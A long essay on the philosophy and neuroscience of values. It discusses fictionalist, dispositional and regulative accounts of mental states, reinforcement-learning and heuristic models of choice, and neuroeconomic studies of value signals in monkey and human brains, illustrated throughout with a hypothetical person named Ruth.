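Mental fictionalists hold that talk of mental states is useful even if there are no such states. In *Defending mental fictionalism*, Toon (2025) argues that the concept of mind is a metaphor. People imagine an inner world with counterparts to things in the outer world of culture, above all speech and writing. On this view, the inner world doesn't exist, but talking as if it did helps people understand what others do. For example, when Ruth's friends call her honest, they speak as if she carried a written rule inside her.

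In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon develops this idea using Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. If children are playing a game in which tree stumps count as bears, "there's a bear behind the hedge" is literally false, but the other players can learn from it where to find a stump. Similarly, people would learn something true about Ruth's behaviour from "Ruth values honesty", even though the sentence involves a pretence about what is inside her. Toon therefore differs from Churchland, who expects a better theory to replace such talk. His view of what the sentence conveys about Ruth's behaviour is closer to Dennett's, but Dennett thinks the sentence itself can be straightforwardly true.

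Fictionalism faces a version of Baker's objection to eliminativism, because pretending itself seems to be a mental state. Critics call this problem cognitive collapse, and Toon claims to avoid it in *Fictionalism and intentionality*. His book *Mind As Metaphor* (2023) locates meaning in public language rather than in the mind, which suggests one way to avoid the problem. Pretence could be something people do together with words, as children do, without starting from a representation in anyone's head.

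Toon also describes the mind as a story that we cannot avoid telling. *Mental fictionalism and the dangers of Cartesian apologia* disputes this, arguing from work in history and anthropology that people in many times and places have talked about what others want and believe without having the concept of a mind. If so, fictionalism may be right about one picture of the inner world but wrong about talk of values, since people can talk about values without that picture.

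Krzysztof Posłajko's anti-realism avoids the problem of collapse by allowing that people have beliefs. He holds that beliefs exist but aren't real, a position that is the subject of Studia Semiotyczne's *Unreal Beliefs* (2025). Beliefs exist because we can truly say that people have them, just as we can truly call something a chair. To be real, they would have to form a natural kind, a category that reflects objective similarities and supports robust generalisations. Posłajko thinks belief fails this test, partly because psychologists seem to use the word for several different mechanisms. On a parallel view of values, it would be true that Ruth values honesty even if honesty, like weeds, was not a category science could use.

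Tadeusz Zawidzki, writing in the same issue, replies that a similar objection would apply to money. What counts as money depends on people's attitudes, and nobody can define it in physical terms, yet economists use the concept to make reliable predictions. Detectives similarly predict what a suspect will do from his beliefs. This is a good reason not to demand a single brain mechanism, although the reply is stronger for belief than for honesty, since a personal value constrains a single act only loosely, as Ruth's white lie showed.

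### Dispositions and commitments

Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to act, reason and feel in certain ways, which requires neither a hidden state nor a pretence. On this view, valuing honesty would mean that Ruth usually tells the truth, feels uneasy when she doesn't, thinks less of people who cheat, and takes "that would be a lie" as a reason against doing something. These dispositions include what she would do in situations that never arise, so no record of her conduct could capture them all. She could also have only some of them. If she never lied but felt nothing when other people did, there might be no yes-or-no answer to whether she valued honesty.

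Schwitzgebel defends this approach partly on practical grounds, since we care about how a belief shows itself, not how the brain implements it. The account can also cover creatures whose internal workings are very different from ours. He thinks current AI systems seem to lack the experiences characteristic of belief, so he would credit them at most with "belief*", which includes the dispositions to act and reason but not to feel.

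Victoria McGeer rejects the assumption, shared by all these accounts, that an observer describes something already there. In *Mind-making practices* (2015), she argues that folk psychology is also a way of forming minds. People learn to regulate what they think and do by norms that others share and enforce, and this makes them easier to understand. Fernandez Castro notes in *Regulation, Normativity and Folk Psychology* (2017) that this regulative view shares the intentional stance's emphasis on norms. In McGeer's view, though, the norms help produce the order that Dennett's observer finds.

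Zawidzki develops a related idea in Studia Semiotyczne, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. To ascribe a belief to someone is to treat her as committed to whatever follows from it. Suppose a man says that his team will lose and then bets on it to win. His friends could conclude that he never believed what he said, but they could also tell him to change his bet or explain himself. People don't treat medical hypotheses this way. Someone who thinks she has Covid and then tests negative gives up the hypothesis rather than demanding that the result change to fit it.

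This fits personal values better than it fits preferences between fruits. If Ruth says that she prefers pears and then takes an apple, nobody minds. If she says that she values honesty and her friends catch her in a serious lie, they will expect an apology and watch her more closely, and she may lie less as a result. Her claim to value honesty would then help to make itself true. Researchers could test this effect by telling some people that they are honest and measuring whether, and by how much, they cheat less than others.

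### Can a pattern cause anything?

People say that Ruth owned up to a mistake because she values honesty. But if her valuing honesty is just a pattern that includes owning up, this explanation seems circular.

Dennett answers that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a causal power. He compares a restaurant in New York with one in Tokyo, each with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York because more passers-by there will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing what the sign means to them affects crowd size more than changing its colour or lettering. An experimenter who varied these things would be testing causes in the ordinary way, and would need to mention beliefs to state the result.

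The reply works if a cause is anything that changes the outcome when it varies. But the experimenter varies the sign, not the beliefs, and a critic can say that the sign affects behavior through brain states alone. The same problem arises with Ruth's choice of fruit. An observer can move the bowls and find that she still takes the pears, which rules out a habit of reaching to the left. He has learned something about what causes her choices, but not that a ranking is one of the causes.

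For Wentworth and Lorell, a person's behaviour is caused by rewards and by her beliefs about her values, both of which are in the brain. Similarly, people queued outside bookshops because of their ideas about Harry Potter, even though he doesn't exist. Fictionalists can explain less about what causes behaviour, because they treat inner causes as part of the fiction. Posłajko accepts that beliefs don't cause behaviour in the way he thinks most people assume, and wants to revise the concept of belief to reflect this.

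Other contributors to Studia Semiotyczne doubt that everyday explanations make this assumption. Brice Bantegnie, who defends dispositionalism, argues that explanations citing beliefs need not be causal. Annemarie Kalis similarly thinks that the sentence "Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her health" implies no theory of inner causes. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile is informative, even though the physical cause lies in the bonds between its molecules. In the same way, Ruth's honesty could explain why she owned up, by showing that it was no fluke.

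On the regulative view, values have a more direct influence, because calling someone honest is a public event that has effects. But those effects come from what people say and how Ruth responds, so they don't show that she valued honesty before anyone said she did.

### When observers find different patterns

McAllister, in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), observes that empirical data exhibit many patterns, which raises the question of which ones matter. Ruth's choices show how easy Dennett's test is to pass. Suppose her ranking puts pears just above apples, she took pears in nine of ten choices between the two, and the ranking has 8 exceptions in total. An observer who swaps the two fruits will have 16 exceptions and need about 74 bits. That is still less than 100, so his ranking also counts as a real pattern. But it is no simpler than the first and is wrong more often, so there is no reason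 to use it.

Suppose she took apples five times and pears five times, which accounts for five of the eight exceptions. The two rankings then need exactly the same number of bits, and their supporters disagree about which five choices were noise. An observer who treats apples and pears as tied, and lists the ten choices between them one by one, needs fewer bits than either ranking, about 42.

Dennett thinks that some rivalries between interpretations cannot be resolved this way. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman called Ella both predict her behaviour reliably over the years but sometimes conflict. Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count it as one of the errors he always expected to make, just as Brown did when he wrongly predicted her dinner order. Dennett concludes that both patterns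 could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which beliefs and desires Ella had. Attempts to infer human values from behaviour face a formal version of the same ambiguity.

Dennett accepts that evidence from Ella's brain in the last moments would favour Brown, but says that both men had agreed to ignore that level of detail to make prediction easier. This seems right about a single case. But if a brain measurement regularly predicted what Ella did whenever Brown and Jones disagreed, it would be odd to keep calling their disagreements noise. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, on which a physical system has a pattern only if a short program can interpret the system as having it. This would also exclude some rival interpretations, because any that needed elaborate special pleading would fail.

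The problem is worse for Wentworth and Lorell, because they want to allow that a person can be wrong about her own values. If her rewards compress equally well in two ways, there is no fact for her to be wrong about where the two differ. Fictionalists can accept two useful stories about the same woman, but then they have more trouble explaining what someone who misjudges her gets wrong. Schwitzgebel can say that Ruth's dispositions do not depend on the observer, and that observers disagree only about which of them the word "honesty" should cover. He thinks our practical purposes should decide such questions, so an employer and a close friend might reasonably decide differently.

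On the regulative view, observers also affect the behavior they observe. If Ruth's colleagues expect complete frankness and her family expects tact, each group will hold her to its own idea of honesty, and she may learn to behave differently with each. Both groups could then describe her accurately, because each would have helped shape the behavior it sees.

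## Models of choice with and without an inner value

An observer who finds a pattern in Ruth's choices still doesn't know how she makes them. Her brain might give each fruit a number and pick the fruit with the higher one, or it might follow a procedure that never uses such numbers. Researchers have built models of both kinds, and some predict almost the same choices.

### Choosing "as if"

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists need not care which kind of model is true. He gave the example of an expert billiards player, whose shots we can predict very well by supposing that he calculates the best path of the ball before each stroke using the right formulas. He doesn't do this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't somehow get much the same result. Economists similarly say that people choose as if they were maximising utility, a number for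 how good each outcome is to them.

An essay on the economics website Evonomics objects that we learn nothing about billiards players from the analogy. Although that does little harm if the aim is only to predict shots, it matters a great deal to anyone looking for utility in the brain. Hayden and Niv say that neuroeconomists have generally assumed it is there.

The early history of utility gives some reason for doubt. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli discussed a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the expected winnings, and the number of possible endings is unlimited, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet people won't pay even $10 to play. Bernoulli explained this by proposing that the subjective value of money grows only as its logarithm.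 On that scale, if we ignore what the player already owns, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $2. But Hayden and Niv point out that any curve that flattens fast enough to fit people's choices in this game fails to fit their other choices. Rules of thumb that don't maximise anything fit people's choices in the game better.

### Learning what things are worth

Reinforcement learning offers an account of how a brain could acquire such numbers. A learner moves between states, takes actions and receives rewards. It is looking for a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state, that will bring in the most reward over time. In value-based methods, the learner keeps an estimate of how much reward to expect from each state onwards, and corrects it using the reward prediction error:

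δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the state the learner leaves, *s′* is the state it enters, and *r* is the reward it receives on the way. *V* is its current estimate of a state's value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The error δ is the difference between what the learner now expects and what it expected a moment ago. The learner adds a fraction of δ to *V(s)*, and the learning rate sets that fraction.

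Suppose Ruth has moved to a new town. She walks down an alley, finds a bakery at the end, and eats a bun that is worth 1 unit of reward to her. Let γ be 0.9 and the learning rate 0.5, and let every estimate start at zero. On her first visit, she doesn't yet expect a reward when she reaches the bakery, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. She doesn't expect the bun either, and nothing follows it, so when she eats it δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and her estimate for the bakery rises to 0.5. On the second visit, she expects a reward as soon as she sees the bakery, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 before she eats anything.

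| Visit | δ on reaching the bakery | V(alley) afterwards | δ on eating the bun | V(bakery) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After many visits, the bakery's value approaches 1, the alley's approaches 0.9, and the bun no longer produces an error. If the bakery then sells out, δ will be −1. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), neuroscientists adopted this model because the firing of certain dopamine neurons reflected the difference between expected and actual value when animals received juice.

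Ruth can't use state values alone to decide which way to turn, so many models also estimate the value of each action, written *Q(s, a)*. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* defines this as the sum of expected future rewards after taking action *a* in state *s*. The learner picks actions with high values. This is very close to what neuroeconomists have in mind, since each option has a number and these numbers determine the choice.

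### Learning what to do

Other algorithms adjust the policy directly. In the actor-critic model, one component, the critic, learns the values of states and uses them to compute prediction errors. A second component, the actor, holds a weight for each action. When an action leads to a positive error, its weight goes up and the learner becomes more likely to repeat it. A negative error has the opposite effect.

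Hayden and Niv describe four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. If a learner starts by choosing at random, its critic will come to predict the average, 2.25 drops. The second action then gives an error of −0.25, which lowers its weight, while the third gives an error of +0.75, which raises its weight. The fourth also gives +0.75, but if the learner happens to try the third more often early on, the third gains more weight. Once the learner always chooses the third action, the critic predicts 3 drops and there are no more errors to learn from.

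The weights may end up at 0, 0, 1, 0. Nobody could tell from them that the second action gives twice as much juice as the first, or that the fourth is as good as the third. Partway through learning, the weights might be something like 0, 0.1, 0.95, 0.2, which don't match the amounts of juice either. The critic does hold a value, but for the situation as a whole, not for any one of the four actions.

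This loss of information could affect behaviour. If an experimenter blocked the third action, a learner with values of 1, 2, 3 and 3 would switch to the fourth at once. A learner with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 would have no reason to prefer any of the remaining three, and would have to learn again which was best. Before the block, the two would behave identically, and an economist could describe both as maximising juice.

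### Comparing one attribute at a time

People can also choose without learning values or policies for the options in front of them. Psychologists have described many heuristics, or decision shortcuts, that work this way. In the priority heuristic, a person compares the options on the attribute that matters most to her. If the difference is big enough, she chooses the better option, and otherwise she moves on to the next attribute. In elimination by aspects, she discards every option that lacks the most important feature, then every option that lacks the next most important one, and so on until one option is left.

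Suppose Ruth is looking for a flat and uses a rule of the first kind. If two rents differ by more than £50 a month, she takes the cheaper flat. Otherwise, she takes the larger one.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Floor area |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 60 m² |
| B | £860 | 50 m² |
| C | £820 | 40 m² |

A woman choosing between three flats might prefer the larger of two when their rents are close, and the cheaper one otherwise. She prefers A to B and B to C, because the rents in each pair are close and the first flat is larger. But A costs £80 more than C, so she prefers C to A. These preferences are circular, so no set of values assigned to the flats fits them. Yet each one follows from a sensible rule, which she can apply without deciding how many pounds a square metre is worth.

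Laboratory studies suggest that people often choose in this way. Hayden and Niv report that participants who can decide which information to uncover tend to look at one attribute across all the options, which is an awkward order for adding up the value of each option in turn. The priority heuristic also reproduces several well-known departures from expected-utility theory.

A system that uses shortcuts can still contain signals that look like value. When a swarm of bees needs a new home, scouts inspect sites that differ in about 20 features that matter to the bees. Each scout checks only three or four of these features, and not very accurately, before signalling to the others how good the site seemed. Scouts for different sites then compete for followers until one site wins. The signals correlate weakly with the quality of the sites, even though no bee works out a site's overall worth.

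### Two experiments with missed rewards

Hayden and Niv cite two human experiments as evidence that people learn policies. In the first, described in *Signals in human striatum are appropriate for policy update* (2011), Li and Daw had people choose repeatedly between two options that paid out with different probabilities. After each choice, participants saw what they had won and what the other option would have paid.

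Someone who tracks the value of each option separately has to compare each outcome with what she expected from that option. A policy learner can ignore expectations and shift towards whichever option just did better. Li and Daw recorded activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from reward, and their results fit the policy learner better. Striatal activity changed in opposite directions in response to the rewards people obtained and the ones they missed, and it did not vary with how much they had expected.

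A later experiment complicates this result. *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (2017) also reports a striatal response to the difference between the obtained and missed outcomes, but the response was weaker when participants had expected their chosen option to do better than the other. A prediction error should weaken in this way, although here the predicted value is relative to the alternative.

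In the second experiment, reported in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015), 28 people learned about pairs of abstract symbols. In the winning pairs, one symbol paid 50 cents three times out of four and the other once out of four. In the losing pairs, the symbols cost 50 cents with the same odds. For half the pairs, participants also saw what the symbol they rejected would have brought. Afterwards, the researchers showed them the symbols in every possible pairing and asked which had the higher value.

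Among the symbols with full feedback, participants picked the better losing symbol more often than the worse winning one, even though the first loses 12.5 cents on average and the second gains 12.5 cents. Hayden and Niv say that policy learning explains this preference, since people had learned to choose the losing symbol and avoid the winning one.

Palminteri and colleagues interpreted their data differently. During training, participants had chosen the better symbol about equally often in winning and losing pairs. If they had learned only a tendency to choose, they should have rated those two symbols alike, but they clearly preferred the winning one. The researchers therefore proposed that people learn values relative to a context. The average outcome of a losing pair is a loss of 25 cents, so losing nothing feels like a gain. But if participants had fully subtracted each pair's average,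 both of the better symbols would have been worth 12.5 cents, and they would have preferred neither. They seem to have adjusted only partly for context. This is evidence against a fixed scale of value, but it doesn't support the claim that there were no values.

Other evidence is divided too. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (2023) found that direct policy learning explained the behaviour of mice better than value learning did. *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (2017) found signals in 39 volunteers that fitted an actor-critic mechanism and others that fitted the updating of action values, so the brain may well do both.

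### Sripada's defence

Critics argue that these rival models still rely on value. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) argues that Hayden and Niv have refuted only a simple version of the theory, in which people always calculate each option's value at the moment of choice.

He begins with policy learning. An algorithm that adjusts its policy has to know which way to adjust it and by how much, and it gets this from the total reward that follows each action. The total adds up rewards as different as food and safety, so it already works as a common currency. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, had made the same point with the learning rule of a standard policy-gradient method, which changes the policy's parameters θ in proportion to

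R<sub>t</sub> ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>)

The part after *R* is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely. *R* is the discounted sum of all the rewards from that moment on, and it sets the size of the change. Walking down the alley gives Ruth no immediate reward, so a rule that used only immediate reward would never strengthen the habit. The discounted total for the walk is 0.9, the same figure the value learner eventually reaches. In a task with a single choice and an immediate payoff, such as the one with the four amounts of juice, reward and value are the same, so it is easy to overlook that the algorithm needs value.

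This argument is sound within limits, and Hayden and Niv had already granted that reinforcement learning presupposes a common scale of reward. But Fox and Loewenstein describe the total as volatile, because the learner works it out from one run of experience and doesn't keep it for later choices. They also trace it to the standard framework's assumption that an animal maximises a discounted sum of expected rewards. Any algorithm that pursues this goal will contain a quantity defined by it. If real animals care about risk, or discount the future differently, value in the classical sense may not exist for them.

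Sripada concludes that since reinforcement learning is widespread in the brain, the common currency must be too. This inference depends on reinforcement learning being widespread, and he acknowledges that some researchers explain habits and other behaviour without it. The brain also may not add everything up while it learns. *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (2026) mentions evidence that people learn about rewards and punishments in separate streams and combine them only when they choose. If so, the common scale would be used at the time of choice, when policy learning doesn't need one.

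Sripada replies to the argument from heuristics that people must somehow decide which heuristic to use. They tend to use simple rules when one or two attributes settle the matter, and to weigh more attributes when many count. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths explain this with a model in which people learn the expected value of each strategy for each type of problem. A strategy's value rises with its accuracy and falls mainly with the time it takes. The model did better than three simpler ones in their tests. Similarly, Wouter Kool and colleagues found that higher stakes led people to plan more carefully, but only in tasks where planning improved the results. If people simply tried harder whenever more money was at stake, they would have planned more carefully in both kinds of task.

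On this view, the currency can also resolve conflicts between systems in the brain. One system might assign 12 units to option A and 4 to option B, while another only selects B. These outputs can't be compared directly because they are in different formats, but the brain could still estimate which system is more rewarding to follow.

The evidence for this is fairly good, though Sripada himself says it isn't decisive. But it assigns value to the rule for choosing rather than to the options. If Ruth's brain scores her rule for comparing flats, it still has no score for flat B. Sripada accepts that people who use a heuristic don't choose directly based on the options' value.

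His last argument concerns inconsistent choices. Suppose an employer is torn between candidate A, who has the better personality, and candidate B, who works harder. When a third candidate very similar to A applies, B's share of the choices typically stays about the same, while A loses about half of his share to the newcomer. This violates the axioms that allow economists to represent preferences by a utility function, but those axioms concern patterns of choice, and Sripada's claim is about a mechanism. In multi-attribute decision field theory, a model of how people deliberate, attention moves at random between attributes, and each option gathers support until one reaches a threshold and is chosen. B gains support when the employer thinks about hard work. A and the newcomer both gain support when the employer thinks about personality, so they split the choices that A would otherwise have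 won. The model therefore produces the inconsistency even though it uses a single scale of value.

Sripada is right that circular or shifting preferences don't rule out an inner scale, but they do limit what anyone could learn from it. The support that A gathers depends on who else has applied and where the employer's attention happens to go, so it isn't a lasting fact about how much he values A. The original theory made the much stronger claim that each option has a worth that exists before the comparison and explains it.

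The reply therefore keeps the idea that value matters somewhere in most decisions, but gives up the claim that Hayden and Niv set out to attack. It also makes the theory harder to test. If researchers find no value signal when someone chooses, a defender can say that value influenced the choice earlier, during learning, or at a higher level, when the person selected a strategy. Sripada answers that each of these is a specific hypothesis that experiments could refute, and that the theory may hold in some areas of psychology and fail in others. That is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but evidence for value in one kind of decision then can't be assumed to apply to another.

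Suppose Ruth became honest because, over the years, telling the truth brought her more trust and less worry than lying did. A scalar reward could have driven all of that learning and left her with only a strong tendency to tell the truth. If someone then asked how much money it would take to make her lie, her brain might not hold a figure, and she would have to work one out on the spot.

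## Neural recordings of subjective value

If Ruth's brain assigns a value to each option, a recording made while she chooses might show it. Neuroscientists have found many signals in mice, monkeys and humans that rise and fall with subjective value. They disagree about whether these signals represent value or only something that tends to accompany it, such as attention.

### An exchange rate for juice

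In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded single neurons in the OFC while monkeys chose between two juices. On each trial, a monkey looked at the centre of a screen, saw how much of each juice was on offer, waited a second or two for a signal, and moved its eyes to the offer it wanted. The amount of each juice and the side it appeared on changed from trial to trial.

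A monkey can't report how much it likes a juice, so researchers estimated an exchange rate from its choices. A monkey that prefers juice A to juice B takes A when offered one unit of each. As the amount of B goes up, it takes B more often, and the exchange rate is the amount of B at which it takes each juice half the time. In one example from *Choices, Values and Neurons* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2010), the rate was 4.1 units of B. The rate varies with the monkey and the session as well as the juices.

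In that session, one unit of A was worth 4.1 units of B. Measuring both juices in units of B puts them on one scale and predicts the monkey's other choices.

| Offer | Value of the A offer | Value of the B offer | Likely choice | Value of the chosen offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 2B | 4.1 | 2 | A | 4.1 |
| 1A or 6B | 4.1 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2A or 6B | 8.2 | 6 | A | 8.2 |
| 2A or 10B | 8.2 | 10 | B | 10 |

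Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of cells, which correspond to different columns of this table. Offer value cells track the value of one of the two offers, regardless of which one the monkey chooses. An offer value cell for A would fire at the same rate in the first two rows and faster in the last two. Chosen value cells track the value of the offer the monkey chooses, shown in the last column, and chosen juice cells show only whether the monkey took A or B. The firing of 505 of the 931 cells (54%) varied with the offer, while fewer than 5% varied with where the juices appeared or which way the monkey moved its eyes. The researchers concluded that monkeys choose between goods rather than between movements.

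The chosen value cells are the most interesting of the three because their firing combines the type and amount of juice at a rate we can learn only from the monkey's choices. That would be hard to explain if the cells were responding only to taste or volume.

The figure of 4.1 depends on the assumption that value increases in proportion to amount. If value instead increased with the square root of amount, 4.1 units of B, and therefore one unit of A, would be worth only about twice as much as one unit of B. The monkey's choices between one unit of A and various amounts of B would be the same in either case.

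*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) reports similar groups of cells in mice, which encode the values of the individual options, the value of the chosen option and the outcome of the choice. But the mouse cells used a spatial code, so separating goods from their locations may not be a general feature of how brains choose.

### Snacks, trinkets and money

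Human studies mostly use functional MRI, which cannot pick out single cells but can cover the whole brain and many kinds of goods. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 of these studies, with 3,857 participants. The rewards and penalties included money, drinks, pictures and social feedback. They left out results from studies that searched only a preselected region, because those would have made the expected regions look more important than they were.

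The meta-analysis measured how often studies reported a peak of activity in the same place. Of the 200 studies that found activity increasing with value somewhere in the brain, 145 found it in the striatum and 112 in the vmPFC. Of the 77 that found activity decreasing with value, only 22 found it in the striatum and 12 in the vmPFC. These counts measure how consistent the locations were, but not how strong the effects were. Many of the studies were small, with a median of 17 participants, so the 88 that reported no increase in the vmPFC may have missed one.

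Bartra and colleagues also tried to separate value from salience, the tendency of important things to stand out. A large win and a large loss are both salient, so a region that tracks salience should respond strongly to both. Its activity would seem to increase with value in a study of wins and decrease with value in a study of losses. The anterior insula, a region folded beneath the side of the brain, showed this mix. In the vmPFC and the front of the ventral (lower) striatum, most results showed activity increasing with value. Both regions responded when people were deciding and when they received an outcome, and to money as well as basic rewards such as food and drink.

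However, receiving a reward is also pleasant, and pleasure is not the same as worth. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes only studies in which participants bid for goods in a Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. Each participant names the most she would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. She buys the item at that price if her bid is at least as high. Her best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to her. Suppose a snack is worth $3 to Ruth. If she bids $5 and the price is $4, she overpays, and if she bids $1 and the price is $2, she misses a bargain.

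*Economic value in the Brain* covers 24 studies and 731 participants. Higher bids were associated with more activity in the ventral striatum on both sides and in the left vmPFC, as in the larger analysis, but also in parts of the right prefrontal cortex.

*Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) describes an experiment in which Chib and colleagues found a single area of the vmPFC that tracked how much people would pay for snacks, trinkets and gambles for money. This result would be expected if the brain valued different goods in a common currency. But each measured block of tissue contains many neurons, and different ones may respond to snacks and trinkets. Later work with decoders found separate codes for food and consumer goods in nearby tissue, as well as a code shared by both.

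*A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) compared results from 466 experiments and found that the value network overlaps with the default mode network in the vmPFC. The default mode network is a set of regions that become more active when people aren't occupied with an outside task, so vmPFC activity alone is weak evidence that someone is valuing anything.

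### Following a single decision

Most of these results are averages over many trials. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) tried to follow individual decisions as they happened. Monkeys learned pictures that stood for 0.05, 0.10, 0.18 or 0.30 ml of juice, with two pictures for each amount. In separate blocks, other pictures stood for four levels of a secondary reward, which the monkeys had learned to associate with juice. They recorded many OFC neurons at once, and the electrical activity of the surrounding tissue, and trained classifiers to recognise the four reward levels.

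The classifiers did better than chance. When the monkeys chose between two pictures, OFC activity alternated between the pattern for one option's value and the pattern for the other's. The alternation also predicted whether the monkey would choose quickly or hesitate. This suggests that the signals are related to deliberation, since signals that recorded only the final choice would not predict hesitation.

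Hayden and Niv object that the classifiers may have learned to distinguish four outcomes rather than four values. A monkey could represent 0.05 ml and 0.10 ml as different things without placing them on a scale, much as Ruth can tell a bus from a train. Using two pictures for each amount shows that the classifiers weren't just recognising pictures, but it doesn't answer their objection.

### Value compared with what?

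Hayden and Niv's other objections apply more widely to the monkey and human evidence. One is that many of the responses depend on what else is available. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, OFC neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. If the neurons were signalling the reward's own worth, the alternative should have made no difference. Hayden and Niv think they were signalling a relative preference. In that case, the monkey had already compared the rewards, and any values it used in the comparison must be somewhere else.

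Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant for changes of menu*, found that a neuron's response to one juice typically didn't depend on which other juice the monkey could have had. A chooser who always followed values this stable would never have circular preferences.

The two results may be compatible, because neurons can adjust to the range of values they encounter. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) describes this adjustment in offer value cells. Within any one setting, a cell's firing rate rises linearly with value, but the slope is shallower when the range of values on offer is wider. Suppose a cell can add at most 20 spikes per second to its resting rate. If offers run from 0 to 4 units, each unit adds 5 spikes per second, and if they run from 0 to 8, each unit adds only 2.5. The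 cell would respond less to the same juice in the second setting, even if its response never depended on the alternative offered in a particular trial.

This adjustment would bias a monkey's choices if the monkey compared raw firing rates. If offers of one juice went up to 4 units of value and offers of the other up to 8, an offer worth 4 units would produce 20 extra spikes for the first juice but 10 for the second. The monkey would then favour the first juice even though the two offers were worth the same. In the same experiments, however, changing the range did not change the monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the adjustment.

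Hayden and Niv are therefore right that nobody can read an option's worth from a firing rate without knowing the setting. But these cells' responses carry more information than a preference ranking. A ranking shows that 3 units are better than 2 and 2 better than 1, while a linear response also shows that the two steps are equal.

Presenting the options one at a time should make it easier to find a value signal that precedes comparison. Hayden and Niv report that activity in several value regions correlates with the value of the first option, but that when the second appears, activity correlates with the difference between the two. Even the response to the first option carries information about how likely the animal is to choose it. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) also found many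 OFC neurons that encoded the difference once the second option appeared. A defender of the value theory would expect such neurons, since something has to carry out the comparison, but finding them in the OFC fits less well with the claim that the OFC mainly supplies the values to be compared.

### Identity, attention and choice

Most OFC neurons in these studies show no relation to value. Among those that do, some fire more as value increases and others fire less. Hayden and Niv suggest that we would see this pattern if the neurons encoded each option's identity and correlated with value only by accident.

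When an experiment uses few rewards, a neuron could easily appear to encode value by chance. Suppose a monkey can receive three rewards, and a neuron responds to each at a different rate that has nothing to do with value. The three rates can fall in six possible orders. The rates increase with value in one order and decrease with it in another, so a third of such neurons would look like value neurons. With four rewards, there are 24 orders and the proportion falls to one in twelve. With five, it is one in sixty.

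The objection is therefore stronger against experiments with a few fixed rewards than against Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's, which offered monkeys many combinations of juice amounts. A code for the juices' identity that only happened to look like a code for value would also have to match the rate at which the monkeys traded one juice for the other. Some neurons fire less as value increases, but this proves little either way, since a brain could represent a single scale using both neurons that fire more and neurons that fire less.

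There is direct evidence that the OFC represents the identity of rewards. In *Segregated encoding of reward-identity and stimulus-reward associations in human orbitofrontal cortex*, Klein-Flügge, Barron and colleagues used the tendency of neurons to respond less when they represent the same thing twice in a row. They taught people that two different pictures predicted the same food, and kept the foods equal in value. Responses in the OFC still depended on which food a picture predicted. The experiment therefore shows that the region represents something besides value, but it doesn't rule out that the region also represents value.

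Individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex also usually respond to several variables at once, which researchers call mixed selectivity. This is a bigger problem for the idea of dedicated value cells than for the idea of a population code, in which value could be one of several variables that can be decoded from the same group of neurons.

Attention is harder to rule out. Valuable things attract attention, prompt learning and cause surprise when they fail to appear, and all three responses affect activity in the same regions. Bartra and colleagues' comparison of gains and losses helps rule out general arousal, but people may still attend more to a prize they want than to one they don't. Hayden and Niv add that experimenters can't control for attention that the subject doesn't outwardly show, and that a task with enough controls may be too artificial to reveal how animals normally choose.

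Their most general objection is that no measure of value is independent of choice, which is also what made the added-explanation test hard to meet. According to the website of Washington University in St. Louis, where Padoa-Schioppa has his laboratory, the researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices and then used it to interpret the neurons' activity. Anything that influences choice will correlate with a value calculated this way.

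In training studies, experimenters can make people prefer an item just by directing more attention to it, and activity in the OFC changes along with the preference. Hayden and Niv argue that the item is worth no more than before, so the activity must track preference rather than value. A defender of the value theory could reply that the training made the item worth more to the person. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem" because no outside standard could show who is right.

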